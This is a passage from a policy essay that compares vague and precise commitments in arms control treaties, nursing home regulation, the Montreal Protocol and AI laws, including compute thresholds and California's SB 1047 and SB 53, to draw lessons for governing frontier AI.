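| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | Whether the committee met, though a company that missed the date could still say it had aimed to |

As of early December 2026 none of these dates has passed, but the companies will probably comply in most cases. Hiring an auditor costs far less than delaying a model, and Anthropic's record suggests that companies keep promises that do little harm to their business. They also have some reason to fear this administration, which used export controls against Anthropic in June.

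Other governments and companies chose looser terms. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company that skips a test can say that the test wasn't appropriate. The promise of alerts is somewhat firmer, because if a serious incident became public, the other signatories could say whether anyone had warned them.

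In January a journalist will be able to ask each company that signed the White House accord to name its auditor, and count how many can. Nobody can check outside testing under the Paris Call this way. But the accord's deadlines are for setting up the checks, and Stan notes that it sets no date for auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, meet its deadline, and still have no completed audit a year later.

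## How vague and precise arms control agreements have fared

Governments have been signing agreements to limit weapons for more than a century, much longer than AI companies have been making promises. These agreements are also a closer model for a deal on AI between countries, because the parties are rivals, no court can force them to comply, and each fears that the others will cheat. Six treaties and proposals are too few to prove much, but comparing them in pairs helps to separate the effect of exact wording from those of inspections, politics and timing.

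### A ban on war and a limit on battleships

In August 1928 fifteen countries signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact, and most of the world's other independent states soon joined. They renounced war "as an instrument of national policy" and promised to settle their disputes peacefully. The pact, about a page long, did not define war and set up no inspections, court or penalties. By September 1939 Japan had invaded Manchuria, Italy had invaded Ethiopia and Germany had invaded Poland, although all three had signed. Japan called its invasion an "incident" and never declared war.

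Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, two law professors at Yale, nevertheless argue in *The Internationalists* (2017) that the pact changed the world. Before 1928, they say, a state could lawfully go to war over something like an unpaid debt and keep any land it conquered. Neutral countries had to treat both sides alike, so they could not lawfully punish only the aggressor. Once states had renounced war, lawyers could overturn these rules one by one. In 1932 the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, cited the pact when he refused to recognise Japan's conquest of Manchuria. After the Second World War, prosecutors at Nuremberg relied on it to charge German leaders with starting a war of aggression.

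Hathaway and Shapiro also counted conquests and found roughly one every ten months between 1816 and 1928, but only about one every four years after 1948. This is weaker evidence for their case than the legal history, in which Stimson and the prosecutors cited the pact by name. Nuclear weapons, American alliances, growing trade and the United Nations Charter all appeared at about the same time as the decline in conquests, and any of them might explain it.

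If Hathaway and Shapiro are right, a vague ban can still matter because it gives later officials something to build on. But that took twenty years and a world war. A vague AI treaty might have a similar effect, but an effect that takes twenty years would come too late for a danger expected within five.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was far more exact. It limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan to 315,000 tons, and France and Italy to 175,000 tons each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

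The treaty had no inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that it didn't need any because battleships were enormous and took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another" soon enough. Spies couldn't detect a ship that was slightly too heavy, but governments thought such small violations hardly mattered. The limits on large warships held until the mid-1930s.

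However, the treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but not how many cruisers a country could have, so the navies competed in building cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons. Britain, the United States and Japan had to negotiate a second treaty, in London in 1930, to limit those too. A law on AI that covered only training runs above some amount of computing power might similarly lead companies to do many runs just below it.

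The five governments had reasons for wanting a limit that were separate from the treaty's exact tonnages. Britain was in debt after the First World War, and many American politicians didn't want to pay for the battleships their navy had planned. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) says governments enter such talks to disarm, to make the balance of power more stable, and to gain an advantage, often all at once. Japan's leaders came to think the ratio put them at a disadvantage, and they gave notice in 1934. The treaty expired two years later, although its limits were still clear.

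### Why inspections can make a state less safe

Between the world wars the same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. Spies couldn't check such limits well, because a factory that builds airliners can quickly switch to bombers and a country with conscription can quickly enlarge its army. Inspectors could have checked them, since the Allies had inspected Germany closely after the First World War and both Britain and France thought the inspections had worked.

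Britain refused to accept inspections itself, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. France was relying on a British promise of protection against Germany, and British ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise if inspectors revealed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

Coe and Vaynman argue that this problem explains much of the failure of arms control. An agreement has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that the state is complying, but not so much that rivals can exploit the information. Sometimes no amount of inspection meets both requirements, and then there will be no deal, however well it is drafted.

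They express the argument as a mathematical model in which one state promises not to arm and another watches it. Suppose that a year of secret arming costs 1 and has a 10 percent chance of producing a weapon that would leave the state 50 better off than having no deal. Cheating is then worth 0.1 × 50 − 1, or 4. Suppose also that complying with the deal is worth up to 10 more than having no deal, and that a cheat loses this if the other side finds out. The other side always learns of a finished weapon and detects an unfinished one with probability t. The cheat's expected loss is

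(0.1 + 0.9t) × 10 = 1 + 9t

which reaches 4 when t is one third. These figures are invented, and they leave out the model's small discount for delay. If spies or satellites can detect at least a third of unfinished efforts, the state will comply and nobody needs inspectors. If they can't, the state has to let inspectors in, and the deal also depends on what else the inspectors might learn.

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on nuclear missiles, but they reached a similar agreement, SALT I, in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then let each side monitor the other's missiles.

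Iraq is the most troubling example. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, although he hoped to restart them once the United Nations lifted its sanctions. Yet he kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

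Rivals who want to check each other's AI projects may face the same difficulty, since someone who enters a data centre to count chips could also learn how to sabotage it. Plan A proposes reducing the problem by publishing most research, which would leave fewer secrets to protect.

One remedy Coe and Vaynman suggest is for a neutral organisation to inspect the state and report only whether it is complying, provided both sides trust the organisation to keep everything else secret. Another is better sensors, which could let each side check compliance from a distance. In a 2026 book, Vaynman adds that governments are more likely to reach an agreement when political change at home, such as a new leader, makes the future uncertain. A state that had expected its rival to cheat may then take a calculated risk on a deal with intensive inspections.

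### Two detailed plans for nuclear weapons

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a detailed plan to control atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mining onwards, and would license and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no Security Council member could veto the punishment. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and give up the ones it had.

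The Soviet Union replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order, so that countries would first ban and destroy all atomic bombs and then discuss controls. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan got no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

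Baruch's plan set out who would do what, in what order and with what penalties, but it gave the Soviet Union little reason to accept. Stalin would have had to admit inspectors and give up his own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. He might have refused any plan, since he had already ordered a crash programme. Some historians also doubt that American leaders wanted a plan he could accept. Inspections were a problem for both sides. In a 1951 report quoted by Coe and Vaynman, the CIA concluded that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to conceal weapons but would also reveal more American secrets.

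The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was equally detailed, and the parties carried it out. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty listed the models by name, including the American Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20. According to NATO (2019), they had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the 1991 deadline, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

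Satellites couldn't verify this treaty, because crews could move the missiles on trucks at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections at any time and place, but the Soviets refused. American officials then realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and other secrets.

In the second round, the Americans proposed access to only one missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Americans knew the Soviets could still hide some violations but thought the checks would be good enough. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country's military strength.

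The agreement allowed up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the five after that, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). The inspections ended in 2001, although the ban was permanent.

In 2013 the United States told Russia it was worried about a new Russian missile, the 9M729. Russia acknowledged the missile's existence in 2017 but maintained that it complied with the treaty, and accused the United States of violations too. *The Moratorium That Was None*, a technical analysis of the missile, concludes that its range is well over the limit. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. Russia then said it would not deploy such missiles first, but abandoned that promise in August 2025.

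The exact range limit helped, because the two sides could argue about how far one missile could fly instead of what counts as a threatening weapon. But they couldn't settle that argument without inspectors both accepted. The treaty's wording can't explain both its early success and its collapse, because the wording stayed the same while the politics changed. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 wanting to spend less on weapons, which fits Vaynman's account. By 2007, according to NATO, Vladimir Putin was publicly talking about leaving the treaty. American officials also resented that it didn't bind China, which was building many missiles of the kind it banned.

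### Germs and chemicals

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention are useful to compare because both ban weapons by their purpose. Under the biological convention of 1972, a country may have germs and toxins only in types and amounts it can justify for peaceful or protective purposes. The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

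The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

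The Biological Weapons Convention failed because nobody could look inside the plants, not because its wording was general. Making anthrax for weapons broke the convention on any reading, which is why the Soviets hid it. But negotiators might not have been able to get a better agreement, since the same equipment makes vaccines and weapons, and the Soviet Union of 1972 would probably have rejected inspections thorough enough to tell which a plant was making. Governments worked on inspection rules from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats but could still expose commercial and defence secrets.

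The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements it. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) describes the OPCW's main methods. Members declare their chemical facilities, and inspectors visit regularly to check the declarations. A member can also request a "challenge inspection" of another member. The OPCW investigates reports of chemical attacks and uses independent laboratories to analyse the samples.

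The convention combines a general ban with exact lists. Someone applying the ban would ask three questions.

1. Is the chemical toxic? It is if its action on living things can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. It doesn't matter how or where somebody made it.

2. What is it for? Every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose. These are peaceful uses such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't rely on toxicity, and law enforcement.

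3. Do the type and amount fit that purpose? A laboratory may need a tiny amount of nerve agent to test gas masks, but it can't explain a tonne that way.

Inspectors use the lists, called schedules, to decide what to check. The first covers the chemicals that pose the greatest danger and have almost no peaceful use. The second covers important ingredients of chemical weapons that also have some commercial uses, and the third covers chemicals that industry uses on a large scale. The convention states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Using an unlisted chemical to poison people is still banned, though its maker may avoid some declarations and inspections.

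Chlorine is the simplest example. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that the world produces more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, far too much for inspectors to track. The negotiators left it off the schedules for this reason, and because they didn't expect anyone to use such an old-fashioned weapon again. But it is still a banned weapon as soon as someone releases it to hurt people. In July 2020, Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* reported that OPCW investigators had found reasonable grounds to hold Syrian government forces responsible for several attacks in March 2017, one of which used chlorine. It was the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a member in this way.

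Novichok nerve agents are a harder test. In March 2018, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with one that was not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. According to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), several Western countries then proposed adding two families of chemicals, covering at least 300 billion theoretically possible molecules, to the first schedule. Russia, which denied any involvement in the poisoning, made five narrower proposals. Members adopted the Western proposal and four of the Russian ones, and the new schedule took effect in June 2020.

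In August 2020, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related chemical that was still not on the schedule, even though the schedule had hundreds of billions of entries. The general ban covered it anyway, so nobody could claim that using it was legal just because it was new.

The general ban is hard to apply in daily work, though. Kelle points out that an official checking a shipment can't see what its owner intends, and may need a chemist's help just to tell whether a chemical belongs to a listed family. The Trench adds that Russia tends to emphasise the schedules over the general ban.

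Agreeing on what the ban means also doesn't make a country admit to breaking it. After the attack on Navalny, Britain and 44 other countries formally asked Russia four questions. Russia sent a long set of documents that didn't address their concerns. Later, 55 countries repeated the request, but as of Kelle's report no country had asked for a challenge inspection.

The chemical convention has still achieved much more than the biological one. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Inspectors and exact lists made that possible, but so did the end of the Cold War, a cooperative chemical industry, and generals who no longer found these weapons very useful. An AI law could copy the convention's design by listing the dangerous abilities that companies must currently test for, while stating that a model can be too dangerous to release even if its danger isn't on the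 list.

### When states prefer vague terms

Governments sometimes choose vague words deliberately. In *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, Koremenos and Hong (2012) looked for a pattern in a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' collection. Trained coders judged how easy it would be to tell whether a country was complying with each agreement.

| Subject | Agreements | Very or somewhat vague | Somewhat precise | Very precise |
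|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 2% | 62% | 36% |
| Security | 47 | 19% | 45% | 36% |
| Environment | 43 | 30% | 49% | 21% |
| Human rights | 41 | 39% | 46% | 15% |

Koremenos and Hong think the pattern depends on what happens when countries interpret the words differently. Suppose two countries agree to abolish child labour, but one defines a child as anyone under 18 while the other uses 15. Each may wish the other shared its definition, but both still prefer this agreement to none. Suppose instead that two rival powers agree only to "reduce ballistic weapons". If one scraps a thousand missiles and the other scraps ten, the first would have been better off without the agreement, so rivals in that position need exact numbers.

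Vague words can also help countries with different laws sign the same text. When countries in the Americas negotiated a human rights convention, 12 of the 23 allowed abortion in some cases. The countries agreed to protect life by law "in general, from the moment of conception", and the words "in general" let each government tell its voters that its law complied.

The statistics support this explanation. Agreements that work only if everyone does exactly the same thing had about six times the odds of being in a more precise category as agreements where countries merely disagreed about the terms. Once Koremenos and Hong accounted for such differences and for the number of parties, human rights agreements were no longer significantly vaguer than security agreements. A weakness of the study is that the researchers had to infer the problem each agreement addressed partly from the agreement itself,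 although different people coded the problem and the wording. *(Im)precision and reservations* (2016), a chapter in Koremenos's later book, also concludes that countries that sincerely want to cooperate may have good reasons to be imprecise.

### "Meaningful human control"

The talks on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight, show how a vague phrase can help and where it stops helping. In 2013 a British campaign group, Article 36, began calling for "meaningful human control" over such weapons. Diplomats have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful arms. The phrase could mean that a person has to approve every target, or only that a commander chooses the area and hour of an attack, so governments and campaigners who disagreed about this could all support it. The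 International Committee of the Red Cross was still using the phrase on 18 November 2026, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

Three days later, a conference in Geneva ended with a promise of further talks to develop rules within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel, which all produce many weapons, opposed this. The final text left open whether the rules would be binding. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a few countries could block the rest. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian, adds that the new rules also need consensus.

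The phrase probably helped to build a large coalition and keep the subject on the agenda, but it did not win over the countries most likely to build the weapons. Those countries objected to binding rules of any kind, so a more exact phrase probably wouldn't have won them over either, and it might have lost some of the hundred supporters.

The drafters now face the problem that Koremenos and Hong describe. If one army waits for a person to approve each target and its enemy doesn't, the first may lose battles, so rivals will want the rule to state exactly what each side gives up. But an exact rule would be very hard to check. The same drone can work with or without human approval, depending on its software, and letting rivals read the software would also show them how to defeat the drone. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, armed rivals will probably refuse such a rule unless someone finds a check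 that works as well as the sensor at the missile factory.

### Does exact wording make states comply?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in the journal PNAS in 2022, is the largest review of whether treaties work. As Democracy Without Borders describes, the review found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* reports that the research covered 53 treaties and found no significant intended effect for those on security.

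The team also compared four kinds of treaty mechanism. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement seemed to help. York University's *Do international treaties actually work* (2022) gives financial sanctions and expelling members as examples. This supports asking why each country would comply. But the studies mostly compared countries that had joined treaties with countries that hadn't, and governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply. An average over many treaties can also hide a success like the INF Treaty. It had no fines, but each side knew that if it cheated, the other could build its missiles again.

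Hoffman and colleagues did not test exact wording. Koremenos and Hong summarise a 2007 study that came closer, in which the political scientist James Morrow examined how armies treated prisoners of war. The clarity of the relevant treaty's rules affected whether each side matched the other's conduct when at least one side had not ratified the treaty, but had no statistically discernible effect when both had.

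Even if precise treaties had a better record, their wording might not be the reason, because governments may write precise treaties more often when the problem is easy. For example, countries might face 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, with one agreement for each. Whatever the wording, they keep 80 percent of the agreements on easy problems and 30 percent of those on hard ones. If they write precise agreements for 80 of the easy problems and 20 of the hard ones, and vague agreements for the rest, they will keep 70 percent of the precise agreements and 40 percent of the vague ones, even though the wording made no difference.

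The limits on battleships are probably an example of this. Governments could write exact tonnages into the Washington treaty because they could already count one another's battleships. They couldn't count aircraft, so there is no equally exact treaty on aircraft that might have failed and made the record of precise agreements look worse.

Precision seems to have helped in two narrower ways. It made some violations easier to identify, as with the range of the 9M729 missile, and it gave engineers something specific to detect at the missile factory. Neither would have helped the Baruch Plan, which gave the Soviet Union no reason to agree. Exact limits alone should therefore raise confidence in a proposed AI treaty only slightly. Inspections that have withstood attempts both to cheat and to steal secrets are better evidence.

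## How vague and precise public policies have fared

A vague treaty usually stays vague, because rival countries rarely accept a common judge. Within a country, a court or an agency can decide later what a vague law means, so lawmakers can leave a phrase open and still expect someone to enforce the law. Lawyers distinguish a rule, which fixes in advance what people may do ("drive no faster than 50 kilometres an hour"), from an open standard, which states a general duty and leaves its application to later judgment ("drive with reasonable care").

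### Paying for precision now or later

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice between them mainly as a question of when to work out what the law requires. Lawmakers who write a rule do that work once, before anyone acts. If they write a standard, each person who is unsure has to get advice, and a court has to do the work again in each dispute. A rule therefore saves work when the same situation recurs often, and a standard does when cases are rare or differ greatly.

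Suppose a rule on storing a certain chemical costs $2 million to research and write, then $1,000 each time someone applies it. A standard requiring "safe storage" costs $100,000 to write, but each case then costs $20,000 in advice and court time. The two cost the same at 100 cases. With ten cases, the rule costs about $2 million and the standard $300,000. With 1,000 cases, the rule costs $3 million and the standard about $20 million. But if those 1,000 cases involve 50 chemicals that each need their own research, the rules cost $101 million, while the standard still costs about $20 million.

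A rule's requirements are also set before people act, so people are more likely to know them. Under a standard, a company may guess wrong, or may exaggerate the cost of a precaution to a court that can't check. Courts reduce the uncertainty over time, since later companies can read earlier decisions.

Kaplow separated the choice between rules and standards from the question of how complicated a law should be. A rule can be one line long, and a court applying a standard can weigh twenty facts. So a critic who calls a bill too vague should explain whether it leaves too much to later judgment or covers too few situations.

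Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and each new model raises new problems. Both facts favour an open-ended standard over a precise rule. But a court would usually interpret the standard only after something had gone wrong, and nobody can take back a model that thieves have copied. An agency can avoid this delay by applying the standard before release, as drug regulators do when they decide whether a new medicine is safe enough to sell.

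### Thirty-one standards against five hundred

When Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) began the nursing home research reported in *The Politics of Legalism*, they shared the common expectation that inspectors would apply exact rules more consistently than vague ones. Australia had adopted 31 broad standards in 1987 after a series of scandals. These said, for example, that a home should respect residents' dignity and provide a "homelike environment". The United States had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, and many American inspectors had to check over a thousand state and federal regulations combined.

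An experienced nurse tested the Australian system by inspecting each of 50 homes at the same time as the official team, without discussing the standards with it. Both then rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". The reliability coefficient for their total scores was 0.93 before they compared notes and 0.96 afterwards, where 1 is perfect agreement. They gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88 percent of homes even before comparing notes.

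American studies had found much less agreement.

| Place | Homes | What two sets of inspectors agreed on |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | 8% of the 437 deficiencies that either cited |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | 58% of the deficiencies that either cited |
| Tennessee | 21 | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first had cited |

These figures exaggerate the difference, because the American studies counted only the problems inspectors cited, while the Australian study also counted the standards inspectors rated as met. Suppose two teams check 500 rules and each cites 20 violations, with five in common. They agree on 5 of 35 cited violations, or 14 percent, but give the same answer on 470 of the 500 rules, or 94 percent. The counting method can't explain the whole Australian result, though, because fewer than half the homes got a "met" rating on 12 of the 31 standards,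 and the inspectors agreed about bad ratings as often as good ones.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite base their explanation of the difference on 103 inspections that they and their colleagues observed in the two countries. No American inspector could keep 500 standards in mind. A team would notice a problem, search for a regulation to cite it under, and then mark the rest as "met", often without checking. One team found such bad problems with the food that it had no time to investigate them properly, so it rated every food standard as met and sent a dietician two weeks later. The long list gave inspectors more discretion, because they could choose which of several regulations to cite, or cite none. Australian teams could discuss all 31 standards one by one and had to explain each rating to the home's managers.

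Exact procedures were also easier to cheat. An American administrator told the researchers, "You can achieve paper compliance without real compliance." For example, if inspectors count how many residents attend activities, managers can wheel sleeping residents into the room.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite admit that their conclusion may be wrong, because all the studies were small and flawed. They measured agreement within two Australian states and suspected serious inconsistency between states. The inspectors also had help that a new law may lack. Industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the standards together, and 93 percent of the nurses in charge of homes had taken a course on them.

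The study also can't separate the effect of having vague standards from the effect of having few of them. In an earlier Wisconsin project, inspectors who used only 11 criteria for the quality of care reached a reliability of 0.78, so a short list of fairly exact rules might have worked as well as the Australian standards.

Two inspectors can also agree and both be wrong. American inspectors watched nurses give out medicine and often found errors in at least 10 percent of cases, while Australian visits consistently missed such errors. Similarly, two safety inspectors who talk to an AI company's staff may form the same impression and both miss a dangerous ability that only a long technical test would reveal. An AI law could combine a short list of broad duties with a few exact tests for dangers that inspectors can't easily see.

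### The Montreal Protocol

In the 1970s scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed to limit them. The original terms, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required each country to freeze its consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from the middle of 1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and 50 percent from July 1998. For halons, used in fire extinguishers, the terms required only a freeze, which began later.

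Governments had not agreed on how large the danger was, whether industry could find particular substitutes in time, or whether 50 percent was the right cut. But the treaty set out how to change the limits. Expert panels would report on the science, technology and costs, and governments would review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards. If they couldn't agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of total consumption could tighten the limits for everyone. New limits would normally take effect six months after countries received notice. This procedure avoided much of the difficulty that stopped the public works in Oakland, which needed seventy separate agreements.

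Governments used the procedure almost at once. The table shows the limits on CFCs in developed countries. Its sources are the 1990 text in the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium and the US Environmental Protection Agency's summary, *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*.

| Agreed in | Half the 1986 level by | Complete phase-out by |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1998 | No date |
| 1990 | 1995 | 2000 |
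| 1992 | 1994, with a cut to a quarter of that level | 1996 |

Governments also added other chemicals to the Montreal Protocol, including HCFCs, which industry had adopted as a less harmful substitute for CFCs. A 1987 plan that specified every substitute would probably have relied on a chemical that governments later decided to ban.

The results are good so far. The United Nations weather agency, WMO (2026), reported that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Weather affects the hole in any one year, so the long-term trend is better evidence. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. WMO expects the ozone there to recover around 2066.

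One precise assumption has caused trouble. The protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because governments believed that only 0.5 percent would escape into the air. Reimann, Western and colleagues re-examined that exemption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026). The expert panels are still working and can consider such findings. Their next full report is due at the end of this year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

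### Precise next steps with an open path

Charles Sabel, a legal scholar, and David Victor, a political scientist, built a general theory of policy partly on this history. They develop it in the book *Fixing the Climate* and in Boston Review's *Can the world meet the challenge of climate change?*. They argue that when nobody knows the best solution, governments should begin with an exact first step and a rough agreement that a problem exists. People close to the problem then try solutions, other experts compare the results, and governments revise the targets and the methods.

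Under the Montreal Protocol, committees of academics, regulators and people from industry reviewed each use of ozone-depleting chemicals. For asthma inhalers, they consulted doctors and manufacturers country by country and allowed exemptions until safe replacements existed. Then they warned the industry that a ban was coming. Governments sometimes relaxed deadlines, so the limits did not tighten steadily.

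Sabel and Victor think regularly revising rules works only if refusing to take part is risky. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it, and a company that ignored the search for substitutes could lose its market. Rich countries also paid almost all of poorer countries' compliance costs. An AI proposal that promises to "review the rules regularly" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the first step, who can change that step, and what a company loses by waiting.

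Battistoni, in *We Need Political Not Technological Innovation*, objects that CFCs were an unusually easy case. Few companies made them, and the replacements were more profitable for the main producers. CFC production was worth about $2.2 billion a year in 1987, whereas the oil and gas industry had revenue of about $2.5 trillion in 2019. The objection applies to AI as well. A chemical company could replace CFCs with another product, but a leading AI company's most capable models are its main business, so a good review procedure won't by itself make the company give them up.

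### When small steps are too slow

Charles Lindblom's 1959 article *The Science of "Muddling Through"* made the classic case for changing policy in small steps. In practice, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. Lindblom thought nobody could solve a complicated problem the way theory prescribes, by ranking every goal and examining every possible policy to find the best, because people lack the information and disagree about the goals. People can agree on a small change for different reasons. In Lindblom's example, liberals in the United States supported extending old-age insurance to strengthen welfare, and conservatives supported it to reduce union demands for private pensions.

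Small steps also let officials learn from each change and correct mistakes fairly quickly. Lindblom admitted that officials working this way could miss an excellent policy that no series of small changes would lead to. Yehezkel Dror, replying in 1964, argued that the method suits only a situation where present policies are mostly satisfactory and both the problem and the available tools stay much the same. AI in 2026 fits all three conditions poorly. If a legislature amends its law slightly each year, the technology may change a great deal between amendments.

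Lindblom's method fails when irreversible harm arrives before the correction. Suppose inspectors need six months to notice a new danger and a legislature needs another eighteen to respond. If a company could lose control of its AI a year after the first sign, the law could come a year too late, however carefully officials review it. With the ozone layer, by contrast, a weak first target meant more damage but left governments time to tighten it.

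Small risks can also add up. If each new generation of models carries a 2 percent chance of a permanent disaster, a government that accepts each generation as a small step will have accepted a 33 percent chance of disaster after twenty generations.

A legislature can shorten the delay without passing a permanent law by giving an agency the power, for a few years, to halt a release if a specified sign appears. Lindblom's method still makes sense for measures such as incident reporting, where a badly designed form does little harm before someone corrects it.

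### Computing thresholds

Several AI laws decide which models to cover by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. More training computation has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the number before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No known model had used that many, so the requirement was aimed at the next generation. The European Union's AI Act set a lower threshold of 10²⁵, which covered the most advanced models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Most of these duties are open-ended standards,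 unlike the precise threshold that triggers them.

Thresholds based on training compute miss efficient models. A common estimate of that compute is six times a model's active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses at each step) times the units of text in its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion units of text for its V3 model of December 2024, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Yet a month later DeepSeek used V3 to build R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best released reasoning model on tests of mathematics and programming.

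The gap widens as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language ability had halved about every eight months. If that continued, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ three years later, less than half the EU's threshold. Developers can also improve a finished model's performance by letting it reason for longer before it answers, and training totals don't count that computation.

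A fixed compute threshold also covers more ordinary models as chips get cheaper. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted over 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Raising the threshold would exclude the mediocre models but miss more of the capable ones that needed less compute, and lowering it would do the reverse. No single number solves both problems, so it matters who can change the threshold and whether the law has another way to decide which models to cover.

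| Law | Threshold | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The Secretary of Commerce |
| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶ and a training cost above $100 million | A state agency, from 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶; some duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state department |

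The EU's law is the most flexible of these. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold after considering its abilities, number of users and other criteria, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it is exceptionally harmless. These exceptions bring back some of the uncertainty of an open standard, but only for models that the threshold classifies badly. The Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

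President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was as easy to revoke as to revise. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, before anyone could learn much from how it worked.

A ban needs a better measure of danger than a reporting rule does, because banning a harmless model does far more damage than requiring a report on it.

### California's two bills

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which took effect in January 2026.

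| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down completely | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
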